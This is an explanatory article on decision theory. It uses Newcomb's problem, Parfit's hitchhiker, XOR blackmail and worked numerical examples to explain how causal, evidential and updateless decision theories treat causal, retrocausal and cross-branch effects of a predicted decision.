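# Causal, retrocausal and cross-branch effects: how a predicted decision influences outcomes

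## Predictors, policies and the tree of observations

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its options will lead to. In most textbook cases, a choice matters only through what it physically causes, as when taking an umbrella keeps someone dry. But an agent may also face a predictor, which acts on a forecast of the agent's behaviour. The predictor can be a lender, a rival or the near-infallible being that thought experiments often call Omega. It may act before the agent chooses, or in a course of events that the agent never sees, and in both cases what it does depends on how the agent decides. A decision can therefore have retrocausal and cross-branch effects as well as ordinary causal ones. An effect is retrocausal if something in the agent's past responded to a forecast of the decision, though no signal travels back in time. It is cross-branch if something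 responded to the forecast in a course of events the agent is not in. Defining these effects exactly requires some formal tools, many of which were developed from one puzzle.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. The open one holds $1,000. The closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or take both, and cares only about the money. A predictor with an excellent record has already made its forecast and left. If it forecast that the agent would take only the closed box, it put the million inside; if it forecast that the agent would take both, it left the box empty. The agent knows all this. The payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets them out, are:

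| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) picks the act with the best causal consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The agent's choice cannot change what is in the closed box, and whatever that box contains, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. So a CDT agent takes both, however likely it thinks the closed box is to contain money.

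Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should pick the act that would be the best news, given everything observed so far, so the probabilities do matter. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the expected values in pounds for an agent who is 95% confident in the forecast. Taking one box has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. An agent who follows EDT therefore takes only one box.

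The predictor need not be nearly that accurate. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) derives the exact condition under which EDT favours one box. Agents who take both boxes must be more likely than agents who take one to receive a "both boxes" forecast, by a margin greater than the small prize divided by the large one. With the standard amounts, that margin is one in a thousand. If the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of agent, an accuracy just above 50.05% is enough. Accuracy is always relative to some population, and *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) specifies that the participants come from some subset of human beings, possibly only those who have read a book on decision theory. The CDT calculation in the causal-modelling paper treats the forecast as the same whatever the agent does, so taking both boxes comes out ahead by exactly the $1,000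 in the open box, however accurate the predictor is.

Schwarz gives two-boxers an argument that is hard to dismiss. Suppose a friend of the agent has seen inside the closed box and will signal which choice is better. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent already knows what a fully informed adviser would say, and so has no reason to wait for the signal before taking both boxes. One-boxers answer that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million. Two-boxers reply that business-class passengers are also richer than the other passengers, but not because they bought business-class tickets.

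*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) rejects the common claim that Newcomb's problem simply rewards irrationality. It grants that a problem could be unfair, for example if a predictor paid only agents who decide by picking the option that comes first in the alphabet. But it argues that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice it expects, however the agent reasons, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. Philosophers still disagree about the puzzle after more than fifty years.

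According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its forecast, while still holding that the act of one-boxing is irrational when the time comes. Both camps can therefore agree on which disposition to cultivate, even though they disagree about whether it is rational to act on it after the forecast.

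A correlation between an act and a good outcome does not by itself make a predictor. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who follows the standard form of EDT gives up smoking, because smoking would be bad news. Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two problems with a test. Offer a CDT agent the chance to bind herself in advance. She will gladly bind herself to take one box, provided the predictor has not yet made its forecast, since that raises her chance of a million. She will refuse to bind herself not to smoke, since that does nothing for her chance of survival. The predictor models her behaviour and acts on the model, whereas the lesion contains no model of her at all. (Which kind of effect is at work in Newcomb's problem is a harder question than it looks.)

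### What an agent will do and what it would do

Some predictors act on a forecast of what the agent will do. For example, a café owner sees a regular customer coming down the street and starts making the usual flat white. She is forecasting an order that is about to happen, and she wouldn't start early for a customer who chose differently every morning.

Other predictors act on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. In an example from the LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, Alice makes it known that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob believes her and does not steal. Alice's readiness to beat him protects her property, even though the beating never happens.

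Alice's threat of revenge deters Bob from stealing. Standard game theory counts this arrangement as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing strategy alone. But it rules the arrangement out under a further requirement, subgame perfection, which allows only threats that would be worth carrying out when the time came. Once Bob has stolen something small, revenge would only make Alice worse off. A CDT agent in her place would let the theft go, and a Bob who could foresee that would steal.

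Whether a forecast is about what an agent will do or what it would do can depend on how the predictor uses the forecast. A bank considering a loan predicts whether the applicant would repay. If it lends, she will either repay or not, but if it declines, the situation it made the forecast about never arises. A general treatment therefore has to cover the agent's behaviour in every situation it might face, whether or not that situation occurs.

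### Histories, policies and environments

The formal setting represents the agent's possible observations as a tree. At each of *n* steps, the agent takes one action from a finite set *A* and then receives one observation from a finite set *O*. A history *h* is the string of observations the agent has received so far. Each node of the tree is a history, and the root is the empty history, ∅. A node has one child for each observation that might come next. A branch is a complete sequence of observations, from the root to a tip of the tree. These branches are possibilities in a calculation and are unrelated to the many worlds of quantum mechanics.

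A policy, π, is a table with a row for every history at which the agent can act, including histories it will never reach. Each row gives an action, or a probability for each action.

The last ingredient is the environment. In an ordinary decision problem, the chance of the next observation depends on what has happened so far, including the actions already taken. A policy-selection environment drops that restriction. It is a function *e* that takes the agent's whole policy and a history, and returns a probability for each possible next observation:

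*e*(*o* | π, *h*) = the chance that *o* comes next at *h*, for an agent whose policy is π.

Because the environment takes the whole table as input, changing one row can alter the probabilities at any node, including earlier nodes and nodes on other branches. The formalism represents a predictor such as Omega by letting some probabilities depend on rows that an ordinary environment could not access, without adding a separate agent.

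*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) formalises Newcomb's problem with four possible observations, one for each sum the agent might receive: nothing, the thousand, the million, or both. The tree therefore has only a root and four leaves. Whether the closed box is full before the choice is hidden from the agent, so it has no node in the tree. The policy is specified by a single number *p*, the probability of taking one box.

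*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) supplies a suitable predictor. It reads *p* and forecasts one-boxing with probability

*p*(2α − 1) + (1 − α),

where α is its accuracy, between 0.5 and 1. At α = 0.5 the *p* drops out and the predictor is flipping a coin. At α = 1 it forecasts one-boxing exactly as often as the agent's policy does it. With the standard amounts, the agent's average payout is 1,000,000 times that probability, plus 1,000 × (1 − *p*). Moving *p* from 0 to 1 therefore changes the payout by 1,000,000 × (2α − 1) − 1,000, which is positive when α exceeds 0.5005. That is the same threshold as in the EDT calculation, reached by another route: no step of it treats the choice as news about the box. The policy is an input to the environment, and the arithmetic asks which input pays best.

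### A tree with two observations

Alice's situation needs a slightly larger tree, with two steps and two possible observations, 0 and 1. At the first step, 0 means nothing is missing and 1 means Bob has stolen. At the second, 0 means Alice has had no further expense and 1 means she has had the expense of pursuing him. The root ∅ has two children, the histories 0 and 1, and each of those has two children, so the tree ends in the four complete histories 00, 01, 10 and 11. Alice can act at ∅, 0 and 1. With two actions at each, she has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 deterministic policies, but only her action at history 1 makes a difference, where she either pursues Bob or lets the theft go.

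The numbers in this example are invented. Bob steals with probability 0.5 if Alice's table has "let it go" at history 1, and with probability 0.02 if it has "pursue". The theft costs her $50 and the pursuit another $100. The dependence at the root is unusual because the probability of the first observation depends on the table's row for a later history. At history 1, the next observation depends on Alice's action in the ordinary way, with pursuing leading to observation 1 and letting it go leading to observation 0.

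To score a policy, multiply the chances that *e* returns along each path to get the probability of each complete history, multiply that by the history's utility *U*, and add up:

*V*(π) = Σ *P*(*h* | π) × *U*(*h*), summed over all complete histories *h*.

This is the policy's prior expected utility, its average value over all branches, computed before any observation. It is 0.5 × (−50) = −$25 for "let it go" and 0.02 × (−150) = −$3 for "pursue".

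Now suppose Bob has stolen the $50, which puts Alice at history 1. If she follows CDT or EDT, she decides based on what she knows at that point. The $50 is gone, and pursuing Bob would bring her loss to $150, so under either theory she does not pursue him. Following either theory therefore commits her to the policy worth −$25, even though she would have preferred the other policy in the morning.

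### Updateless decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) has Alice act on the morning's calculation. Wei Dai proposed it in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where the agent is a program with source code *S*. The program receives an input *X*, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output. For each possible output, it calculates how the worlds it cares about would run if *S* returned that output on *X*. It then returns the output with the highest expected utility across all of those worlds, including those that *X* seems to rule out.

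This original version, UDT1.0, chooses one row at a time. At history *h*, the agent picks the action that maximises prior expected utility, given what it expects to do at other histories. According to the wiki entry, EDT calculates expected utility conditional on the action and the observations, whereas UDT1.0 conditions only on the action. A later version, UDT1.1, chooses the whole table at once. It finds the policy π with the greatest *V*(π) and then takes the action in the row for whatever history the agent has reached. Alice pursues Bob under either version. The two versions can choose differently when the best action in one row depends on the action in another, because changing one row at a time may miss an improvement that requires changing two together.

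UDT1.1 defines the best policy but doesn't give a practical way to find it in large trees. Alice's eight policies are quick to check, but a tree with two actions, two observations and ten steps has 1,023 histories at which to act, and so 2^1023 deterministic policies.

An updateless agent still uses its observations to find its place in the tree, and so to know which row of the table applies, but it keeps the other branches in the sum. One of Dai's examples shows how little difference this makes when there is no predictor. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and a logarithmic rule scores its accuracy. The best output is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same as with ordinary Bayesian updating. In the worlds where the first ball is white, the agent never uses the row for a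 first red ball, so those worlds add the same amount to every option for that row and cannot affect the choice. They matter when something in them depends on the row the agent is now filling in.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, find the same preference for whole policies in earlier work by the philosopher David Gauthier, and they give a general argument for it. An agent who selects policies loses nothing by having the wider choice, because it can always choose the policy of conditioning on everything it sees, whereas an agent who always conditions cannot imitate every policy. The argument is sound when policies are judged from the root of the tree, before the agent has observed anything. But on the one occasion in fifty when Bob steals anyway, Alice ends the day $100 poorer than she had to be, and she knows this when she acts.

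## The three kinds of effect and how they are defined

If Alice is the kind of person who pursues thieves, she loses another $100 whenever Bob steals, but Bob steals far less often. Her decision affects her in two ways, through what happens after she makes it and through Bob's prediction of it. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024) names these two kinds of effect and a third. It is a sequence of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum by a pseudonymous researcher who works on formal versions of updateless decision theory. The first post, from March 2024, introduces the names for use in the later ones.

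### The definitions

A causal effect is an effect on the agent's future. It can happen by ordinary means, or because something in the future acts on what it thinks the agent did.

A retrocausal effect is an effect of an agent's decision on the agent's past, and it exists because something in that past was predicting the decision. Diffractor also calls these effects retroactive. The post's examples are Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he predicts that she will pay him once she is safe. In XOR blackmail, the chance of receiving a demand for money depends on whether the recipient would pay it.

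A cross-branch effect occurs when an agent's decision influences a course of events that the agent is not in, because something there predicts what the agent would do here. The example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega tosses a coin and, on heads, rewards only an agent who would have paid on tails. Diffractor also calls this kind "acausal", which can mislead because other writers use that word for any influence that works through prediction, including the retrocausal kind.

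Retrocausal and cross-branch effects both require a predictor, so giving up smoking has no retrocausal effect in the smoking lesion problem, which has no predictor.

Diffractor's wording pairs retrocausal effects with what the agent *will* do and cross-branch effects with what it *would* do. The pairing is only approximate, because Bob's forecast, like that of a bank considering a loan, can turn out to be about either. Whether or not he steals, Bob makes the forecast before Alice would choose whether to pursue him, and this order makes the effect retrocausal.

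### What the sequence was for

Diffractor wanted to turn UDT into an algorithm that could run with limited computing resources. UDT1.1 is far from that because it has to compare so many policies. A cleverer search doesn't help in general, because for any policy there is an environment that gives a good outcome to an agent who follows exactly that policy at every history, and a terrible outcome to every other agent. An agent that has to be ready for every possible environment therefore can't safely skip any policy.

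So Diffractor gave up on covering every environment and looked for a method that picks one action at a time, as UDT1.0 does, and settles for a policy that small changes cannot improve. Such an agent needs to know how slightly raising the probability of one action at one history would affect the rest of the tree. These effects are divided into three kinds, causal, retrocausal and cross-branch. The decision rule in Diffractor's fourth post adds together terms for all three, estimating them from beliefs the agent held at different times. The rule also has a fourth group of terms, which Diffractor had not expected. These correct for cases where committing early has a special power that the later agent will fail to take into account, and do not represent a fourth place in the tree where effects can occur.

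Diffractor planned ten posts, with the algorithm in the eighth, and published the third on 12 April 2024. In December 2025 the Alignment Forum listed only five, and no sixth appears to have followed, though the description of *UDT1.01* on LessWrong still lists the algorithm as forthcoming. The published posts give the definitions in full but describe the decision rule mostly in words, and Diffractor warns that the proof that the rule is optimal needs worryingly strong assumptions.

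### Causal effects through later observers

Causal effects include those that occur because later parties respond to what they believe the agent did, which covers most of what people call reputation. An effect can therefore depend on someone else's opinion of the agent without being retrocausal or cross-branch.

Suppose Nadia owes the last $1,000 of a loan and could default without any legal penalty. In two years she will apply for a mortgage, and the lender will read her repayment record. A low rate would be worth $3,000 to her, and the lender will offer it with probability 0.9 if the record shows that she repaid and 0.2 if it shows that she defaulted. Repaying is then worth 0.9 × 3,000 − 1,000 = $1,700 and defaulting is worth 0.2 × 3,000 = $600, so a CDT agent repays. Nobody has to predict her decision for it to affect the offer, because the lender reads a record of what she did.

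The lender reads the file to predict whether Nadia will keep up with the mortgage, which is a different decision from repaying the first loan. The low rate is a causal effect of repaying the first loan, and it may also be a retrocausal effect of how she would behave once she has the mortgage. The kind of effect therefore depends on which decision is being considered.

The lender acts on what it believes she did, based on records that contain mistakes. Suppose one in ten repayments is recorded as a default, and one in ten defaults as a repayment. Her chance of the cheap rate is now 0.83 if she repays and 0.27 if she defaults, so repaying gains her $1,680 on the mortgage, down from $2,100 but still more than the $1,000 she owes. If the entries were random, the lender would still act on its beliefs about her, but repaying would no longer improve her chance of the cheap rate.

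A lender can instead act before Nadia has done anything. In one of Diffractor's examples, a bank uses a brain scanner to lend only to people who would predictably pay the money back. Suppose the loan is worth $5,000 to Nadia, the final payment is again $1,000, and no later lender will hear whether she paid. If the scanner is reliable, people who would make the final payment come out $4,000 ahead, and people who wouldn't are refused the loan and get nothing. But when the payment falls due, Nadia already has the money, and paying brings no future benefit. A CDT agent would default at that point, so the bank refuses to lend to her at the start.

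Both lenders want to know the same thing about Nadia, but only the scan poses a problem for CDT, so a concern for reputation is not by itself a reason to abandon the theory.

The definition does cover one sort of case that CDT leaves out. If the mortgage lender has lost the repayment record, it might consult the old brain scan to work out whether Nadia repaid. The lender is in her future and is acting on what it thinks she did, so the effect is causal under Diffractor's wording. But the scan was complete before she chose, so her choice can't alter it, and a CDT agent would ignore the effect. Diffractor may not have had such a case in mind, but the causal kind as worded is somewhat wider than the set of consequences CDT counts.

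### A positional test

Diffractor defines the three kinds of effect in words and gives no rule for telling from the tree which kind an effect is. The test below is a reconstruction from those definitions and isn't part of the sequence. Let *h* be the history at which the agent decides, and *g* a history at which that decision changes the chance of the next observation.

- If *g* is *h* itself, or continues *h*, the effect is causal.
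- If *g* is an earlier stage of *h*, the effect is retrocausal.
- If neither history continues the other, the effect is cross-branch.

Any two nodes of a tree fit exactly one of these descriptions, so every effect gets one label. In a large tree, most positions are cross-branch. In the ten-step tree with 1,023 histories, an agent deciding after its fifth observation has 5 earlier stages behind it and 31 histories at or after its own position, which leaves 987 on other branches. Most of these need not matter in practice, because the agent's decision has an effect there only if something there is predicting the agent.

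Alice's tree has room for all three kinds once it includes one more predictor. Suppose that after a day without a theft, her insurer decides whether to add a $10 surcharge. It is less likely to do so if it predicts that she would pursue a thief. At history 0, where nothing is missing, a further expense now means the surcharge. At history 1, where Bob has stolen, it still means the cost of pursuing him. Alice's row for history 1 then changes the chances at three places:

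| Where the chance changes | What might come next | If she would let it go | If she would pursue | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅, the start of the day | Bob steals | 0.5 | 0.02 | Retrocausal |
| 0, nothing missing | The insurer adds a surcharge | 0.2 | 0.1 | Cross-branch |
| 1, Bob has stolen | Alice pays for a pursuit | 0 | 1 | Causal |

Bob's response is retrocausal because the start of the day is an earlier stage of history 1. The insurer's response is cross-branch because histories 0 and 1 split at the first observation and neither is a continuation of the other.

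The definitions must compare the chances of the *next* observation, not the overall chances of each outcome. The overall chance of a day with no theft and no surcharge is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 if Alice would let a theft go, and 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 if she would pursue. Most of this increase comes from Bob, since the figure would still rise to 0.784 if the insurer ignored her policy and kept its chance of a surcharge at 0.2. But the whole increase might look like a cross-branch effect, because the outcome lies on a branch Alice isn't in when she decides.

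The test depends only on what the agent observes, so it gives an odd result for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the box before the agent chooses but the agent sees the contents only afterwards.

### The same split in an updating rule

A similar three-way division appears in an updating rule that Diffractor points to, though the rule was not designed to classify effects. It comes from Vanessa Kosoy, the researcher behind infra-Bayesianism, a theory of agents that plan for the worst case within a set of environments. In ordinary updating, an agent keeps only what may happen from the present history onwards. Under Kosoy's rule, it also keeps the probability of reaching that history and the share of expected utility that comes from never reaching it. An agent that keeps all three will agree with the plans its earlier self would have made.

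The reason is simple arithmetic. For any history *h*, the prior expected utility of a policy splits into two parts:

*V*(π) = *P*(*h*) × (average utility if *h* happens) + *P*(not *h*) × (average utility if *h* doesn't happen).

An agent at *h* that keeps only the average utility if *h* happens cannot tell whether its action raises *V*. Diffractor associates causal effects with what may happen from *h* onwards, retrocausal effects with *P*(*h*), and cross-branch effects with the whole second part.

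The match is only approximate, as Alice's case shows. If she would let a theft go, days without a theft contribute 0.5 × (−2) = −$1.00 to the total, because a 0.2 chance of a $10 surcharge costs $2 on average. If she would pursue it, they contribute 0.98 × (−1) = −$0.98. The insurer's response halves the average cost of a day without a theft, but Bob's response nearly doubles the number of such days, so the second part of the sum barely changes. That part therefore combines a retrocausal change with a cross-branch one, while the positional test keeps them separate.

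### Naming a problem after one of its effects

The classification applies to individual effects, so a single problem can contain several kinds. In Parfit's hitchhiker, paying the driver has a retrocausal effect and also the causal effect of costing the agent money. A problem described as retrocausal is best understood as one in which the retrocausal effect determines what the agent should do.

One way to find which effect determines Alice's choice is to stop the predictors from responding to her policy, one at a time. When both Bob and the insurer respond, letting a theft go is worth −$26.00 and pursuing is worth −$3.98, so a UDT agent pursues. If the insurer instead adds the surcharge with probability 0.2 whatever she would do, pursuing is worth −$4.96 and letting the theft go is still worth −$26.00, so she should still pursue. If only Bob stops responding and he steals half the time, pursuing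 is worth −$75.50 and letting the theft go is again worth −$26.00, so she should let it go. She should also let it go if his chance of stealing is fixed at 0.02, since that is worth −$2.96 and pursuing is worth −$3.98. Whether she should pursue therefore depends on whether Bob's forecast responds to her policy, and in this sense Alice faces a retrocausal problem.

A problem's name depends on the amounts as well as on the shape of the tree. If the surcharge rises to $2,000 and nothing else changes, the same tree with the same two predictors becomes a cross-branch problem. Pursuing is still better, at −$199 against −$225, but for a different reason. If Bob steals half the time whatever she would do, pursuing is better, at −$175 against −$225. If the insurer's chance of a surcharge stays at 0.2, letting the theft go is better, at −$225 against −$395, because a quiet day now costs her $400 on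 average and she does better to lose $50 to Bob.

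## Effects on the past through prediction

Alice's readiness to pursue a thief makes theft less likely, so her decision lowers the chance that she will ever have to carry it out. Other decisions raise the chance that the agent will face them. Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and transparent Newcomb all depend on effects like these, and CDT, EDT and UDT don't all agree on any of them.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

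In a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller dying in the desert. He offers to take her to the city if she agrees to pay him $10,000 on arrival. He will have no way of making her pay, but he is remarkably good at telling whether people mean what they say. He predicts in the desert what she would do in the city, and drives on without her if he expects her to keep the money. In their version, Yudkowsky and Soares set the fare at $1,000, give the driver an accuracy of 99%, and count being left to die as a loss of $1,000,000.

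Suppose the traveller cares only about her life and her money. If her policy is to pay, she gets the lift with probability 0.99, and her average loss is 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $19,900. If her policy is to refuse, she gets the lift only when the driver makes a mistake, and her average loss is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000. With these amounts, payers do better than refusers whenever the driver's accuracy exceeds about 50.25%.

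Suppose she has reached the city and is standing at a cash machine. A CDT agent keeps the money, because the rescue is over and paying would bring her nothing. An EDT agent keeps it too, because she already knows she is safe and would learn from paying only that she is $10,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves 99 out of 100 such agents behind.

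A UDT agent pays the fare once she is safe in the city. She evaluates this part of her policy by its effect on expected value at the root of the tree, where a policy of paying raises her chance of a lift from 0.01 to 0.99. Her advantage of $970,100 is the gain from the better chance of rescue minus the expected cost of the fare.

CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves in the desert if they could, for instance by signing a cheque for the driver to cash later. The theories differ only on a traveller who could not do so and is already safe.

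### XOR blackmail

In XOR blackmail, the agent does better by making her own situation less likely. A homeowner's house has a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost $10,000 to deal with. A predictor knows whether the house has termites and can perfectly forecast whether she would pay if it sent her a letter asking for $100. It sends the letter only if either the house has termites or she will pay on receiving it, but not both (XOR is short for "exclusive or"). The letter explains all this. The predictor doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

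| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $10,000 | Letter, loses $100 | $199 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter, loses $10,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $100 |

The payer's average loss is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.99 × 100 = $199. The refuser's is 0.01 × 10,000 = $100.

An EDT agent who has received the letter pays, because if she pays, she can be sure that her house is sound and that she has lost only $100, whereas refusing would mean that she has termites. But payers get termites just as often as refusers do; the predictor just doesn't send them a letter when they have termites. If the predictor repeated the scheme every year for a century, a payer could expect one infestation and 99 letters, at a total cost of $19,900, while a refuser could expect one infestation and one letter, at a total cost of $10,000.

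A CDT agent refuses, because the termites are either there or not and $100 will not change that. A UDT agent also refuses, but her reason is that refusing cuts the chance of receiving the letter from 99% to 1%. (The owner cannot yet see whether she has termites, which complicates their place in the classification.)

CDT and UDT give different answers if the story changes slightly. Suppose the predictor writes to every homeowner and has already released termites into the houses of those it expects to refuse. Ignoring any termites that arrive naturally, payers now lose $100 and refusers lose $10,000. The CDT agent still refuses, because paying can't remove termites already in the house, and the EDT agent still pays. The UDT agent switches to paying, because her policy now affects whether she gets termites rather than how many letters she gets.

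### Transparent Newcomb

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a variant of Newcomb's problem, which they credit to Gary Drescher (2006), in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave behind the $1,000 in the first. Unlike in the original problem, the agent sees what is in the second box before she chooses, so the effect of her choice on its contents is clearly retrocausal.

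Suppose an agent can see that both boxes are full. A CDT agent takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. An EDT agent would take only one box if the million were hidden, but here she also takes both, because she can see the million and has nothing more to learn about it. *When to take one box, when to take two* reports that advocates of both theories widely regard taking both as the rational choice. A UDT agent takes only the box containing the million and leaves the thousand behind.

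In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) calculate how much taking both boxes costs when the predictor is 99% accurate. An agent who would take both expects 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000, because the second box is almost always empty when she arrives. An agent who would leave the $1,000 if she saw that the second box was full expects 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases in which the predictor is wrong about her and the second box is empty, because she can then take the $1,000.

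Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same as the hitchhiker's problem, and the arithmetic supports them. With their fare of $1,000, the payer ends up $979,010 better off than the refuser in the desert, which equals the gap between the two agents here. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people are swayed by imagining money left in a box in one case and death in the desert in the other, or that cheating a rescuer feels wrong. If gratitude explains the intuition that the traveller should pay, that intuition is poor evidence for UDT, since a CDT agent who cared about the driver might pay him too. An indifferent machine that asked the traveller to burn the $10,000 would be a cleaner test.

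### Agents who set out to prove the predictor wrong

Transparent boxes create a difficulty that closed ones do not. Suppose the predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts that the agent will take one box, whatever she sees. She might decide to take both boxes if the second is full and only the second if it is empty. Whether the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, her choice then makes its forecast wrong, which contradicts the assumption that it is reliable. MacDermott and colleagues point out that assuming 99% accuracy does not help, because the predictor would still be wrong about her every time.

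An agent with the opposite plan, who takes one box if the second is full and both if it is empty, will make any prediction correct, so the story does not determine whether she finds the second box full. *When to take one box, when to take two* raises both cases and concludes that transparent versions are "not entirely coherent".

One way out, which MacDermott and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Christopher Meacham, is to forbid agents from adopting rules that would falsify the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to change what the predictor forecasts. They make the prediction depend on the agent's decision rule, meaning her response to each thing she might see. The predictor then asks, "What would she do on seeing a full box?", which is how Yudkowsky and Soares word the problem. With a perfect predictor, the two wordings give these results:

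| Agent's rule | Predictor asks "Will she take one box?" | Predictor asks "What would she do on seeing a full box?" |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | Box is full | Box is full, she gets $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Box is empty | Box is empty, she gets $1,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | Either forecast comes true | Box is full, she gets $1,000,000 |
| Both if full, one if empty | Neither forecast comes true | Box is empty, she gets nothing |

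With the first question, the contents of the box depend on what she does, which in turn depends on the contents. The second question removes this circularity, because the contents depend on only one row of her policy, and that row is the same whatever she sees. A policy-selection environment has this feature built in. The contrary agent in the last row no longer makes the prediction wrong. The predictor forecasts that she would take both boxes if she saw a full one, so it leaves the box empty, and she takes the empty box.

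The best policy depends on what the predictor forecasts. Suppose it fills the box only if it forecasts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it *empty*. The contrary agent, who takes one box if it is empty and both if it is full, now does best. The predictor fills the box, she sees that it is full, and she takes both for $1,001,000.

The repair makes much of the predictor's record impossible to check. A forecast about a full box can be tested only when the agent sees a full box, and a 99% accurate predictor shows an empty one to 99 out of 100 agents who would take both. Similarly, the driver never learns whether the people he left in the desert would have paid. If he picked up everyone he met and they all happened to be honest, his record would look just as good as that of a driver who could spot a liar. So a traveller who hears that all his passengers have paid still doesn't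 know that refusing to pay would have lost her the lift.

### Whether the effect is a reason to act

The argument for paying the driver starts from the claim that his decision to stop depended on what the traveller would choose in the city. If she had been going to choose differently, he would have made a different forecast. If an agent should take into account everything that depends on her choice, whether it comes earlier or later, then the traveller at the cash machine should take the rescue into account when deciding whether to pay.

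Causal decision theorists deny that the rescue depends on the traveller's choice. They hold that some earlier state of hers, such as her character or her way of making decisions, caused both the forecast and the later act. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* models Newcomb's problem this way. The agent's decision theory influences both the prediction and the act, but the act does not influence the prediction.

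One-boxers can still do better in this model. Suppose someone switched a whole population from EDT to CDT, and let Δ be the resulting rise in the probability that the predictor forecasts "both boxes". The paper shows that, with the standard amounts, CDT has the higher average payout only if Δ is below one in a thousand, the same margin at which EDT starts to favour one box. If the predictor can detect the switch at all reliably, the EDT population will be richer. But this ranks theories for a population, and a causal decision theorist can accept it without agreeing that any individual should take one box.

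Both sides can agree on how two imaginary experiments would turn out, but they disagree about which one is more like a person making up her mind. In the first, travellers who reach the city decide whether to pay by a coin toss that the driver could not have foreseen, so whether they pay has no connection with whether he stopped. In the second, an experimenter gives travellers a firm rule, to pay or to refuse, before they meet the driver, and those with the rule to pay get the lift. MacDermott and colleagues describe randomly assigning acts as a way to learn what a CDT agent needs to know, and randomly assigning decision rules as a way to learn what an agent using an updateless version of CDT needs to know.

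Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other. The calculators may have a common origin in human history, but that is not why they match, since calculators built by humans and by aliens would also agree. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing the first with a green one would leave the second pink. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between two systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence". They argue that a good enough predictor stands in this relation to the agent because it contains a model of her reasoning. An earlier state may well have caused both the forecast and the act, but it caused the act through her reasoning, and the forecast is accurate because the model reaches the same conclusion.

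This answer has a gap. If the traveller's reasoning is a fixed function, it must logically give the same output for the same input, so asking what would have happened if the output had been different means supposing something impossible, like 6288 + 1048 equalling 7337. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the lack of a satisfactory theory of such suppositions is the main drawback of their approach compared with CDT. MacDermott and colleagues add that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent could discover these dependencies by observation and experiment.

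The answer also does not apply to every predictor. *When to take one box, when to take two* describes realistic predictors that sort people into categories, such as graduate students in philosophy, and predict that each person will do what most people in their category have done. One student's change of mind would not affect the prediction. Similarly, if a driver judged travellers by their age and clothes, his decision to stop would not depend on what this traveller concluded, however good his record. Such cases favour the CDT agent, and most actual predictions about people are probably closer to them than to the calculators.

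Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, accepts both CDT and a common cause, and still takes one box. Ellery Eells had earlier supposed that some unknown factor caused both the forecast and the agent's intention. In that case, an agent who knows her own intention learns nothing more about the forecast by acting on it, so she should take both boxes. Spohn proposes that the common cause is the decision itself. If the agent decides early enough for the predictor to notice, her decision causes the forecast and, later, the act. Deciding to take one box therefore has good consequences through ordinary forward causation.

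Spohn's model is the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka devised in 1983. A scientist offers $10,000 to anyone who by midnight intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of misery. A brain scanner checks the intention, and the money does not depend on drinking the toxin. Spohn thinks a rational person decides before midnight to drink it and then does so without reconsidering.

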